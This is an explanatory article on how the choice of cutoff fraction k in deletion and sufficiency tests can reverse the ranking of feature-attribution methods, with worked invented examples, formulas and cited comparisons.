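# Why rankings of attribution methods can flip with the cutoff fraction k in deletion and sufficiency tests

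## What do deletion and sufficiency tests measure, and where does the cutoff come in?

An attribution method gives each part of an input a score for how much that part mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "the movie was good!" as positive. An attribution method scores each word, and a sensible method gives "good" the largest score. Researchers call these parts features. They can be words or word pieces (tokens) in a text, pixels in an image, or columns in a table. Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

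Researchers often use deletion and sufficiency tests to compare attribution methods. A deletion test removes the features that a method ranked highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A sufficiency test keeps those features and removes everything else. Both require a cutoff k, the share of features to delete or keep, counted from the top of the method's ranking. The method that scores best at k = 10% may not score best at k = 50%.

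Six ways of ordering features recur in the published comparisons:

- Gradient methods take the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, so a feature scores high if a tiny change in it would move the output a lot.
- Integrated gradients averages that derivative along a straight path from a neutral input, such as a black image or a row of padding tokens, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature.
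- LIME runs the model on many perturbed copies of the input, fits a simple model (usually a linear one) to the results, and uses its coefficients as scores.
- Occlusion covers or removes one feature or patch at a time and records the drop in the output.
- Attention scores are the weights that a model's own attention layers place on each token.
- A random ordering shuffles the features, and provides the floor that a useful method has to clear.

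### The test, step by step

No answer key exists for these orderings, because nobody knows how much a given word truly mattered inside a neural network. One substitute is to compare the top-scored words with words that people highlight as evidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text data sets with such highlights, call agreement with people plausibility. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. A person may highlight "good" in a sentence where the classifier in fact went by the exclamation mark. To test faithfulness, researchers have to go back to the model and change its input:

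1. Run the model on the full input, and note the class it predicts and the probability it gives that class.
2. Score every feature with the attribution method.
3. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Take the top k%.
5. Delete those features, or keep only those features and delete the rest.
6. Run the same model again, without retraining it, and note the new probability of the class from step 1, even if the model now prefers another class.
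7. Compare the two probabilities, and average the result over all the inputs in the data set.

A fair comparison repeats this for each attribution method with the same model, the same inputs and the same k.

In an invented example, a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative and gives a ten-word review a 0.90 probability of being positive. With k at 20%, the tests use the two highest-ranked words. The probability of "positive" is 0.35 without those two words and 0.80 with only those two.

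### The three scores

ERASER has a formula for each test. Write $x_i$ for an input, $r_i$ for the set of top-ranked features, and $m(\cdot)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to class $j$, the class it predicted on the full input. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x_i)_j - m(x_i \setminus r_i)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x_i)_j - m(r_i)_j$$

In the example, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the prediction depended on the deleted words. Lower sufficiency is better because it means the chosen words were nearly enough on their own. The two scores come from altered inputs with no words in common, since the deletion test keeps the bottom 80% of words and the sufficiency test keeps the top 20%.

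Both scores lie between −1 and 1. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence rose when its supposedly important words were removed. Negative sufficiency means that its confidence was higher on the fragment than on the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues found negative sufficiency for LIME on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension data set, where the score averaged −0.079 over several cutoffs.

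The size of a score means little unless it is compared with the score for a random ordering, because deleting any words may change a model's prediction. On FEVER, a fact-checking data set, comprehensiveness in ERASER (again an average over cutoffs) was 0.212 for LIME, 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random scores. Attention was therefore barely better than chance.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, use a third score next to these two, the log-odds score:

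$$\text{log-odds}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x_i^{(k)})}{p(\hat{y} \mid x_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, and $x_i^{(k)}$ is the input with its top k% of words replaced by padding. A lower score is better. If replacing the two words in the example with padding also reduces the probability to 0.35, the score is log(0.35/0.90), or −0.94 with natural logarithms. The score has no lower limit. If the probability fell to 0.001, the score would be −6.8.

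The name is misleading because the formula is the log of a ratio of two probabilities, not of two odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, $p/(1-p)$. In the example, the true log-odds change by −2.82, three times as much. The difference is largest when the model is almost certain to begin with. If the probability goes from 0.999 to 0.99, the log ratio is only −0.009, while the true log-odds fall by 2.3.

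Sanyal and Ren trace the score to *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which did measure log-odds. Shrikumar et al. erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to turn one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, and recorded the change in log-odds between the original and the target digit. Before Sanyal and Ren adopted the ratio of probabilities, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) had used the same formula under the same name, also with padding and a 20% cutoff. Other versions use real odds. For example, *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) subtracts $\log(P/(1-P))$ after masking from its value before masking, so a larger number in that version means a larger fall.

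### Same names, different numbers

The sign of comprehensiveness also needs checking. In the appendix to Sanyal and Ren's paper the formula is

$$\text{Comp}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\hat{y} \mid x_i^{(k)}) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_i)$$

with $x_i^{(k)}$ now standing for the sentence with the top k% of words deleted. This is ERASER's formula with its two terms swapped, and yet the text beside it still has higher scores as better. Taken literally, it would give a good explanation a negative number.

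The results tables suggest that this is a mistake in the write-up, not in the experiments. For DistilBERT, a compact language model, on the movie-review sentences of the SST-2 data set, integrated gradients has a log-odds score of −0.950 and a comprehensiveness of 0.248. The negative log-odds score shows that the probability fell, and under the appendix's formula a fall would give a negative comprehensiveness. So the tables almost certainly follow ERASER's sign. Anyone who codes the formula as printed but still treats higher as better will rank the methods in reverse order.

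Other papers vary the quantity itself:

- *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the original probability.
- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted class changes, and leaves the size of the fall out of account.
- *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) has ERASER's formulas intact, but its wording exchanges the two operations, with sufficiency as the test that removes the top tokens.
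- *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the tests to language models that write free text, where the quantity to track is often the log probability of a fixed response. With that choice, comprehensiveness on a single input becomes the log-odds score with its sign reversed.

Chen and colleagues use ERASER's sign convention, but they call the score at a single cutoff AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), which in ERASER means an average over several cutoffs.

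For the single deletion in the invented example, from 0.90 to 0.35, these conventions give six different numbers:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, ERASER | 0.90 − 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Comprehensiveness, sign as in Sanyal and Ren's appendix | 0.35 − 0.90 | −0.55 |
| Comprehensiveness as a share of the original probability | 0.55 / 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Comprehensiveness as a changed prediction | "positive" becomes "negative" | 1 |
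| Log-odds score, Sanyal and Ren | log(0.35 / 0.90) | −0.94 |
| Change in true log-odds | log(0.35 / 0.65) − log(0.90 / 0.10) | −2.82 |

### What stands in for a deleted feature

An image classifier that takes a fixed grid of pixels cannot take an image with missing pixels, so the experimenter needs a replacement rule for what to put in their place. For images, the usual choices are zeros, a blurred copy of the picture, or random values. For text, the experimenter can delete the words and close up the sentence, or replace each word with a padding token, a blank marker that keeps the sentence at its original length.

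Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, make the rule for filling in removed features a separate term in their definitions. This is useful because the attribution method only orders the features, and the experimenter chooses what replaces them. As is common in image work, they use zeros for deletion tests and blur for tests that add features back. Their random option draws values from a normal distribution with the input's mean and variance.

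The rule matters because altered inputs can be unlike anything in the model's training data. Some of the fall in probability may then come from the input being unusual rather than from the loss of important features. Sarpong and Commey list this as the main limitation of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Sanyal and Ren use padding for the log-odds score and deletion for comprehensiveness, so these two columns in their tables differ in both replacement rule and formula. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, uses padding for all three scores and reports that deletion gives similar results. This is some evidence that the choice of rule matters little, but it covers only the five text data sets and two language models tested.

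### Why the test needs a cutoff

ERASER's two formulas take a set of words, $r_i$, as input. Some models supply this set because they first extract a snippet of the text and then classify using only that snippet. Attribution methods instead give each token a score on a continuous scale. An average movie review in ERASER has 774 tokens, so it gets 774 scores, with no boundary between important and unimportant tokens. Because the tests must either keep or delete each token, the experimenter has to choose a cutoff in the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues concede that turning scores into sets "forces us to pick a particular threshold k". For each data set, they chose the average length of the human highlights.

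Other researchers use different cutoffs. Sanyal and Ren use 20% in their main tables. Lu uses cutoffs between 10% and 50% to limit how far the altered texts stray from normal ones. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens.

Unlike a fixed count, a percentage cutoff scales with the length of the input, so the same percentage can cover very different amounts of text. At 20%, the deletion test removes about three tokens from an average example in e-SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, and about 950 from an average medical article in ERASER's longest data set.

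Applying a cutoff also discards most of the information in the scores. The test uses only which words are in the top k% and ignores their order and the gaps between their scores. Suppose one method ranks "good" first and "movie" second in the ten-word review, and another ranks them the other way round. At a cutoff of 20%, the same two words are deleted for both methods, so their test scores are the same. At 10%, "good" is deleted for one method and "movie" for the other, and their test scores may be far apart.

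### From one cutoff to a curve

The natural remedy for an arbitrary k is to vary it. A deletion curve plots the change in output against k as experimenters remove features one at a time, from most to least important. Sarpong and Commey describe the version common in image work, which plots the prediction itself. The prediction drops quickly under a good ordering, and a random ordering serves as the baseline. A comprehensiveness curve is the same curve upside down, so it rises early under a good ordering. The keep-only test has its own curve, which experimenters trace by adding features to an empty or blurred input.

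Labels need checking as carefully as signs. In Møller and colleagues' formula for the deletion curve, the top $d - i$ of the $d$ features remain after $i$ removals, so the least important features are removed first. This is the keep-only curve read backwards, not the curve from a comprehensiveness test.

Under a given replacement rule, the deletion curves of all attribution methods share the same two endpoints. At k = 0 nothing has been removed, so comprehensiveness is zero, and at k = 100% everything has been removed, so the order of removal no longer matters. Methods can differ only between these endpoints. Computing the full curve for the average movie review would take more than 770 extra model runs per method, so experimenters compute only a few points, or just one.

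Sanyal and Ren's main table for DistilBERT on SST-2 reports comprehensiveness at a single cutoff, k = 20%. The score is 0.310 for one version of discretized integrated gradients, their variant of integrated gradients that follows a path close to real words. Ordinary integrated gradients scores 0.248, and gradient times input, a simple gradient method, scores 0.112. Each score is one point on that method's curve. The lead of 0.062 is the gap between the top two curves at 20%, and a reader with only that column cannot tell whether the gap is wider at 10% or whether the order has reversed by 50%.

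## How can the better method at one cutoff be the worse one at another?

Even with ordinary models and methods, a ranking can flip when two attribution methods make their mistakes at different depths of the ordering. Suppose one method puts the most important word first and irrelevant words in the next few places. A second method puts all the important words at the top, but with the most important one last among them. The second method does worse if the test deletes one word and better if it deletes five.

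### A ten-word example

In an invented example, a classifier labels a ten-word review positive with a probability of 0.90. Each word adds a fixed amount to this probability, so deleting the word lowers the probability by that amount whatever else is missing. The strongest word, w1, contributes 0.32. Words w2 to w4 contribute 0.12 each, w5 contributes 0.04, and w6 to w10 contribute 0.01 each. The contributions add up to 0.77, so an empty review has a probability of 0.13.

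Method A's ordering begins w1, w6, w7, w8, w2, and method B's begins w2, w3, w4, w5, w1. Comprehensiveness at each cutoff is the sum of the contributions of the deleted words. At 30%, for example, it is 0.32 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34 for A and 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 for B. The "best possible" column gives the score for deleting the words in their true order, starting with w1.

| k | Word added for A | Score of A | Word added for B | Score of B | Best possible | Better method |
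|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | w1 | 0.32 | w2 | 0.12 | 0.32 | A |
| 20% | w6 | 0.33 | w3 | 0.24 | 0.44 | A |
| 30% | w7 | 0.34 | w4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | B |
| 40% | w8 | 0.35 | w5 | 0.40 | 0.68 | B |
| 50% | w2 | 0.47 | w1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | B |

A scores higher up to 20%, and B scores higher from 30%. A ranks the strongest word first, so it has the best possible score at 10%. The next three words in its ranking add almost nothing, and by 40% its score is 0.33 below the best possible. B's top five words are the five that matter, so it has the best possible score at 50%. But B ranks w1 fifth, which lowers its score by 0.20 at each of the first three cutoffs and has no effect once w1 is among the deleted words.

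A misplaced word affects the score only over a certain range of cutoffs. Whether method A or method B looks better depends on whether k falls in the range where A's mistakes hurt its score or the range where B's do.

### Why only the top set matters

Zhou and Shah (2022) prove in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that even an average over every deletion step depends only on the ordering, not on the size of the scores. A single cutoff uses even less information because it also ignores the order within the top k%, as the example of "good" and "movie" showed. Ten words have 3,628,800 possible orderings but only 252 possible top fives, so at k = 50%, 14,400 orderings share each top five and its test score. At k = 10%, there are only ten possible sets.

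It follows that the gap between two methods at a given k comes entirely from the words that one has in its top k and the other does not. Write $A_k$ and $B_k$ for the two top sets and $c_i$ for the contribution of word $i$. With additive contributions,

$$\text{Comp}_B(k) - \text{Comp}_A(k) = \sum_{i \in B_k \setminus A_k} c_i \; - \sum_{i \in A_k \setminus B_k} c_i$$

The first sum covers words that only B has chosen, and the second covers words that only A has chosen. At 50%, both methods have chosen w1 and w2. B has also chosen w3, w4 and w5, worth 0.28 together, and A has also chosen w6, w7 and w8, worth 0.03 together, so B leads by 0.25. At 100%, every method has chosen every word, so all methods tie.

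A method can do well at a small k by finding the strongest feature, but at a larger k it has to find the whole relevant set. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes comprehensiveness as a measure of whether an explanation identifies all the features that contribute to the model's confidence. That description fits only if k is large enough to include them all. In the ten-word example, A has the best possible score at 10% even though it has identified only one of the five most important words.

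### One decisive word or many mild ones

The cutoff at which the two methods swap rank depends on how the contribution is distributed across the words, even when neither method's ordering of the words changes. The table below varies only the split between w1 and the next three words. The total contribution stays at 0.77, and w5 to w10 keep their values.

| Evidence | w1 | w2, w3, w4 (each) | A and B at 20% | A and B at 40% | B leads from |
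|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive word | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.57 and 0.08 | 0.59 and 0.16 | 50% |
| Original example | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.33 and 0.24 | 0.35 and 0.40 | 30% |
| Evenly spread | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.32 | 0.23 and 0.52 | 20% |

If one word decides the prediction, B stays behind A until it reaches that word, but if four words matter about equally, A's early success gives it only a small lead and B overtakes it at the second word. Two experimenters who test the same two methods at k = 20% could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one uses texts with a single decisive phrase and the other uses long reviews full of mild praise.

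*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between real data sets. In the question-answering set SQuAD v2.0, the prediction depends on one span of text that contains the answer. In the IMDb movie reviews, sentiment is spread over many words. Each method's score is the area under the keep-only curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. On SQuAD, the attention scores of the model's last layer got 60.08, almost level with the 59.16 for DePass, a method that traces each token's share through the model's layers. On IMDb the two were far apart, with attention at 11.89 and DePass at −15.84, which is worse than the 1.49 for a random ordering. These scores combine many cutoffs, so they do not show whether or where the two methods' curves cross. The data sets also differ in task, so the change in the gap may not be due only to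 how the evidence is spread.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, try to infer from the curves how the evidence is distributed. Their test keeps or removes words at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores, and they vary the expected share of words kept or removed from 5% to 95%. They interpret a good sufficiency score at a small share as a sign that a method has found compact evidence, and good comprehensiveness across many shares as a sign of broad coverage. By this reading, gradient times input is more precise about the most important words, while their own method, Grad-ELLM, covers more of the evidence.

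The claim about precision is the weaker one. It is based on areas under whole curves, and most methods beat random scores only when the share was above one half. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the top-ranked words may be in the wrong order, or that the model may need more context before any words help.

### The same percentage in short and long inputs

Input length can also change the cutoff at which the ranking flips, because a 10% cutoff means 2 words in a 20-word input but 50 words in a 500-word input. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) uses cutoffs as low as 1%, which is 0.18 words in its average movie-review sentence (18 words) and about 3.6 words in its average medical abstract (363 words).

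Lengthening the text can change the cutoff fraction at which the ranking flips, and the size of the change depends on whether the evidence grows with the text. Suppose we add 90 irrelevant words to the ten-word review and both methods rank them last. B still starts to score better at the third word, but that word is now at 3% of the input instead of 30%. At 10%, both methods' selections contain all ten original words, and the methods tie at 0.77. If we tested only at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, we would see no difference between them.

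Suppose instead that the evidence grows in proportion to the input's length. Each original word becomes a block of ten words that share its contribution equally, and each method ranks the blocks as it ranked the original words. The input again has 100 words, but B now takes the lead at the 29th word, or 29% of the input, which is close to the original crossing. A percentage cutoff is therefore comparable across lengths for a long review with opinions throughout, but much less so for a long document with one relevant sentence.

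A fixed count has the opposite weakness. Sentence pairs in e-SNLI have 5 to 113 tokens (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*), so the top four tokens make up 80% of the shortest pair and under 4% of the longest. On the shortest pairs, any two methods will choose mostly the same tokens. Kamp and colleagues call the resulting rise in agreement "sentence length bias", although they measured the overlap between explanations and did not run deletion tests.

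One precaution is to separate inputs by length. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) plots one set of curves for Yelp reviews of about 30 tokens and another for reviews of about 120. It reports that integrated gradients gradually overtook occlusion as more tokens were removed.

### Averages can flip when no input does

Published comparisons usually report an average over a data set. The ranking by that average can flip even if one method wins at every cutoff on some inputs and the other wins at every cutoff on the rest, because the sizes of the wins can change with k.

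Concentrated evidence produces large differences early in the curve. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, compare two four-feature linear models that both output 1.0. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. If an attribution method orders the features perfectly for both, deleting the top feature lowers the output by 0.4 in the first model and 0.7 in the second. After three deletions, the output has fallen by 0.9 and 1.0. The same can happen with two inputs to one model, so an input with one decisive word can affect the average more at a small k than at a large one.

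The following invented example has two ten-word inputs, again with additive contributions, and two new methods, C and D:

- **Concentrated input:** One word contributes 0.50, another 0.06, and the other eight 0.02 each. C ranks all ten correctly. D puts a 0.02 word first, the 0.50 word second and the 0.06 word last.
- **Spread input:** Five words contribute 0.12 each and five contribute 0.02 each. D ranks the five stronger words first. C alternates between weak and strong words, starting with a weak one.

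| k | Concentrated: C | Concentrated: D | Spread: C | Spread: D | Average: C | Average: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

At every cutoff in the table, C wins on the concentrated input and D wins on the spread input. Both leads last until 90%. Yet C has the better average at 10%, and D has it from 20% on.

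The gap between C's and D's average scores is the average of their gaps on the two inputs. At 10%, C leads by 0.48 on the concentrated input and trails by 0.10 on the spread input, so its average lead is 0.19. At 20%, D's selection includes the decisive word, and C's lead on the concentrated input shrinks to 0.04. C still trails by 0.10 on the spread input, so it trails by 0.03 on average. Counting wins instead of averaging scores would give each method one win at every cutoff shown.

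Real data sets contain inputs that favour different methods. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ranked four attribution methods and a simple edge detector on each of 10,000 small images. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agreed across images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ignores the model. The average scores had narrow confidence intervals because there were so many images, but scores varied widely between images. The experiment covered only one image classifier.

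Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, found a similar result for text. For each input, they chose the attribution method whose top words changed the model's output most when masked. With k fixed at 20% on the MultiRC reading-comprehension data, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.42 for the best single method to 0.59, on a scale where 1 is the fall from blanking the whole text. Some gain was almost inevitable because the selection rule closely resembles the test, but the size of the gain indicates that the best method on average scored well below the best method for many individual inputs. On movie-review sentences the gain was much smaller, from 0.54 to 0.57.

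Averaging can also hide flips. Suppose a data set contains the original ten-word review and a second review with the same contributions, on which A uses B's ordering and B uses A's. The ranking flips between 20% and 30% on both reviews, but in opposite directions, and the two methods' average curves are identical at every cutoff.

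## Can any ordering of features be best at every cutoff?

In the ten-word review, deleting the words in their true order, starting with w1, gives the best possible score at every cutoff, so a method with that ordering could never score worse than another. A and B swap places only because both of their orderings contain mistakes. For some models, no ordering is best at every cutoff, so two methods can swap places even if neither ordering contains a mistake.

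### When one ordering is enough

Møller and colleagues give a condition under which one ordering is best throughout. Write $v(T)$ for the score of a set of features $T$. In a deletion test this is the fall in probability when we delete $T$, and in a keep-only test it is the probability that remains when we keep only $T$. For each size $n$, let $T_n^*$ be the set of $n$ features with the highest score. The condition is that each best set contains the next smaller one:

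$$T_1^* \subset T_2^* \subset \dots \subset T_d^*$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The best pair is then the best single feature plus one more, the best three are the best pair plus one more, and so on. Møller and colleagues call this property monotonicity, a word that more often means that scores never fall as a set grows. "Nested sets" is less ambiguous.

If the best sets are nested, the ordering with the largest area under its curve also gives the best set at every size. The argument has five steps:

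1. Take any ordering. Its top $n$ features are one of the possible sets of size $n$, so their score cannot exceed $v(T_n^*)$.
2. This is true at every size, so the ordering's average score cannot exceed the average of $v(T_1^*), \dots, v(T_d^*)$.
3. Because the best sets are nested, we can turn them into an ordering. We start with the feature in $T_1^*$, then take the one that $T_2^*$ adds, then the one that $T_3^*$ adds, and so on.
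4. The top $n$ features of this ordering are exactly $T_n^*$ at every size. Its average therefore reaches the limit from step 2, and no ordering has a larger area.
5. Any other ordering with the same area must also have the best score at every size, because it could only make up for a shortfall at one size by beating the best score at another.

Conversely, if the best sets are not nested, no ordering can be best at every size, because the top sets of any ordering are nested. For example, an ordering's top three features always include its top two.

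### Why additive models qualify

In an additive model, like the one in the ten-word example, the best set of size $n$ contains the $n$ features with the largest contributions, because swapping any of them for a feature outside the set cannot raise the total. The best set of size $n+1$ adds the feature with the next largest contribution, so the sets are nested.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, derive the same ordering from a formula for the area. The feature in position $j$ contributes to the curve at that position and every later one, or $d-j+1$ times, so the area is largest when the largest contributions come first. They extend the result to increasing functions of additive models, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability. The conversion changes the size of each fall in probability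 but not which set of features causes the largest one. For smooth models of this kind, integrated gradients finds the best ordering.

Features can also interact without breaking the condition. In a three-feature example adapted from Hama and colleagues, the features contribute 3, 2 and 1 on their own, but the first two overlap and contribute only 3.5 together. The best single feature is the first, and the best pair is the first and third, which scores 4. These sets are nested, so ranking the first feature, then the third, then the second is best at every size.

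Shapley values, a common attribution method, nevertheless give a different ordering. They average a feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features. Here they are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the second feature ranks above the third, and the Shapley ordering scores only 3.5 at size two.

### Two synonyms break the condition

When words are redundant, a deletion test may have no ordering that is best at every cutoff. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one of the three adjectives may not change the prediction.

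A smaller invented example has three words. Words a and b are synonyms, and either of them alone supplies 0.6 of the score. Word c supplies 0.2. Deleting a costs nothing as long as b is still there, so the best single deletion is c, with a drop of 0.2. The best pair is a and b, with a drop of 0.6, and it does not contain c. Since a and b are interchangeable, three orderings cover every case:

| Order of deletion | Drop after 1 word | After 2 words | After 3 words | Mean |
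|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.400 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.467 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.333 |
| Best set of each size | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.533 |

No ordering matches the last row at every cutoff. The order a, b, c has the largest mean but does worse than c, a, b at the first cutoff.

Two standard methods produce these two orderings. Occlusion gives c a score of 0.2 and each synonym a score of zero, so it ranks c first. Shapley values split the 0.6 equally between the synonyms, so each scores 0.3 and ranks above c, which scores 0.2. Both methods calculate their scores correctly, but the occlusion ordering does better when the test deletes one word, and the Shapley ordering does better when it deletes two.

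If the best sets are nested, a flip proves that both orderings are imperfect. When features are redundant or interact, a flip doesn't necessarily mean that either method is at fault, because the best set at one k can be unrelated to the best set at another. But a poor ordering can also cause a flip in a model with synonyms, so an experimenter would need to know the best set at each size to tell the two cases apart.

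### How far apart the best sets can be

The best set of k inputs for a classifier can change almost arbitrarily with k. *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem* (Cover and Van Campenhout, 1977) proves this for measurements used to tell two groups apart. Any ranking of the possible sets of measurements by error rate can occur for some pair of normal distributions, provided that adding a measurement never makes a set worse. The best single measurement can therefore be missing from the best pair, and the best pair can have nothing in common with the best three. The theorem is about choosing inputs for a classifier, not explaining one prediction, and it does not show how common such cases are.

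For some kinds of score, a single ordering can still come close to the best at every size. In *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026) study scores with diminishing returns, where adding a feature never lowers the score but raises it less as the set grows. They prove that some ordering always has at least 73% of the best possible score at every size. They also give a case where every ordering drops to 80% of the best or less at some size.

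Keeping synonyms fits this pattern because the second synonym adds nothing once the first is kept. Deleting them does not fit, because the first deletion causes no drop and the second causes a drop of 0.6. The guarantee therefore does not cover the deletion example, where the ordering c, a, b gets only a third of the best score when two words are deleted, and a, b, c scores zero when one word is deleted.

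### Are the best sets nested in real models?

Few experiments directly test whether one ordering can be best at every cutoff, but Zhou and Shah provide indirect evidence. For each movie-review sentence in SST-2, they searched for the ordering of words that maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over all set sizes. Their beam search builds an ordering from the top down and keeps only the most promising partial orderings at each step. If the best sets for this score were nested, with each containing the smaller ones, keeping one partial ordering would be enough, because the best pair would always be the best single word plus one more. But the score rose as they kept more partial orderings, with little gain beyond ten, so the best sets cannot have been nested in every sentence.

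Even so, the orderings from this search had an average comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME, the best of the five existing methods. On average, their curves were ahead at every depth in both the deletion and the keep-only test. So a method can outperform the others at every depth without finding the best possible set of features at every size.

In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a direct search for the best small set of image regions with a greedy search, which adds whichever region helps most at each step. They divide each image into 64 regions and look for the best eight. There are 4.4 billion such sets, so they can test only a sample. Starting the ordering with regions from the set they found, then continuing greedily, raised the area under the keep-only curve from 0.843 to 0.868 on images that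 CLIP ViT-L/14 had classified correctly.

This gain suggests that the best sets are not nested, because greedy search would find all of them if they were. But the gain may also reflect a difference in what the two searches optimised. The direct search used only the keep-only score, whereas greedy search probably optimised a deletion score as well, since it took about 4,100 model runs per image, roughly twice what 64 regions need for one score.

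*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* describes a search for a separate set of words at each of four cutoffs between 5% and 50%, instead of a single ordering. With a standard BERT classifier on BoolQ, a data set of yes/no questions about passages, these sets had an average comprehensiveness of 0.728, against 0.520 for LIME. On FEVER the gap was smaller, 0.377 against 0.339. The gains do not isolate the effect of dropping the nesting requirement, because the search also tested candidate sets on the model and kept the best. For inputs of about ten words or fewer, the paper also includes a check of every possible set, which would show whether the best sets are nested.

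### Training on random cutoffs

Møller and colleagues concede that nesting is "arguably unrealistic" for many real models. They also suggest that anyone who presents a single heat map implicitly assumes it, and would otherwise have to report "different maps for different k". That is too strict, because a single map can also be a compromise between cutoffs. Their own method, Ra-NEM, is a compromise of this kind. It trains a masking network to score the pixels of an image so that the top-scored ones do well at randomly drawn cutoffs:

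1. Run the image through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and pass its internal representations to the masking network, which gives each pixel a score.
2. Add random noise to the scores, so that pixels with similar scores sometimes change places, and sort them.
3. Draw a cutoff at random, keep the pixels above it and replace the rest with zeros, blur or random values.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image and note the probability of the class it originally predicted.
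5. Adjust the masking network to raise this probability, using a smooth approximation because a hard cutoff gives no useful gradient.

In the main experiments, each training image went through this with six cutoffs, one from each sixth of the range. Møller and colleagues trained a separate masking network for each of four image classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and tested it on 1,000 others against eight existing methods. The score was the keep-only area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. Besides integrated gradients, the table includes three of the rivals:

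- RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results.
- NEMt is an earlier masking network that picks out a set of important pixels and was not designed to rank them.
- IBA (information bottleneck attribution) is another method that perturbs the input. It has no version for ViT.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
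| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Its average over the four was 0.494, against 0.423 for NEMt and 0.422 for RISE. Møller and colleagues don't count its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over integrated gradients on ViT among the differences they call highly significant. When they retrained Ra-NEM five times for ResNet50, it scored between 0.581 and 0.602, always above RISE but below the 0.607 in the main comparison. With one cutoff per training image instead of six, its ResNet50 score was 0.520, lower than for RISE or IBA.

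These areas do not show which method leads at 5% or 10%, and Møller and colleagues report no scores at single cutoffs. Their closest measurement is the average share of pixels they had to replace with zeros before the predicted class changed. On ResNet50, this share was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE. On ConvNeXt, it was 21.2% for Ra-NEM and 43.8% for RISE. Ra-NEM's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from large cutoffs, although Ra-NEM could still do worse than RISE at very small ones.

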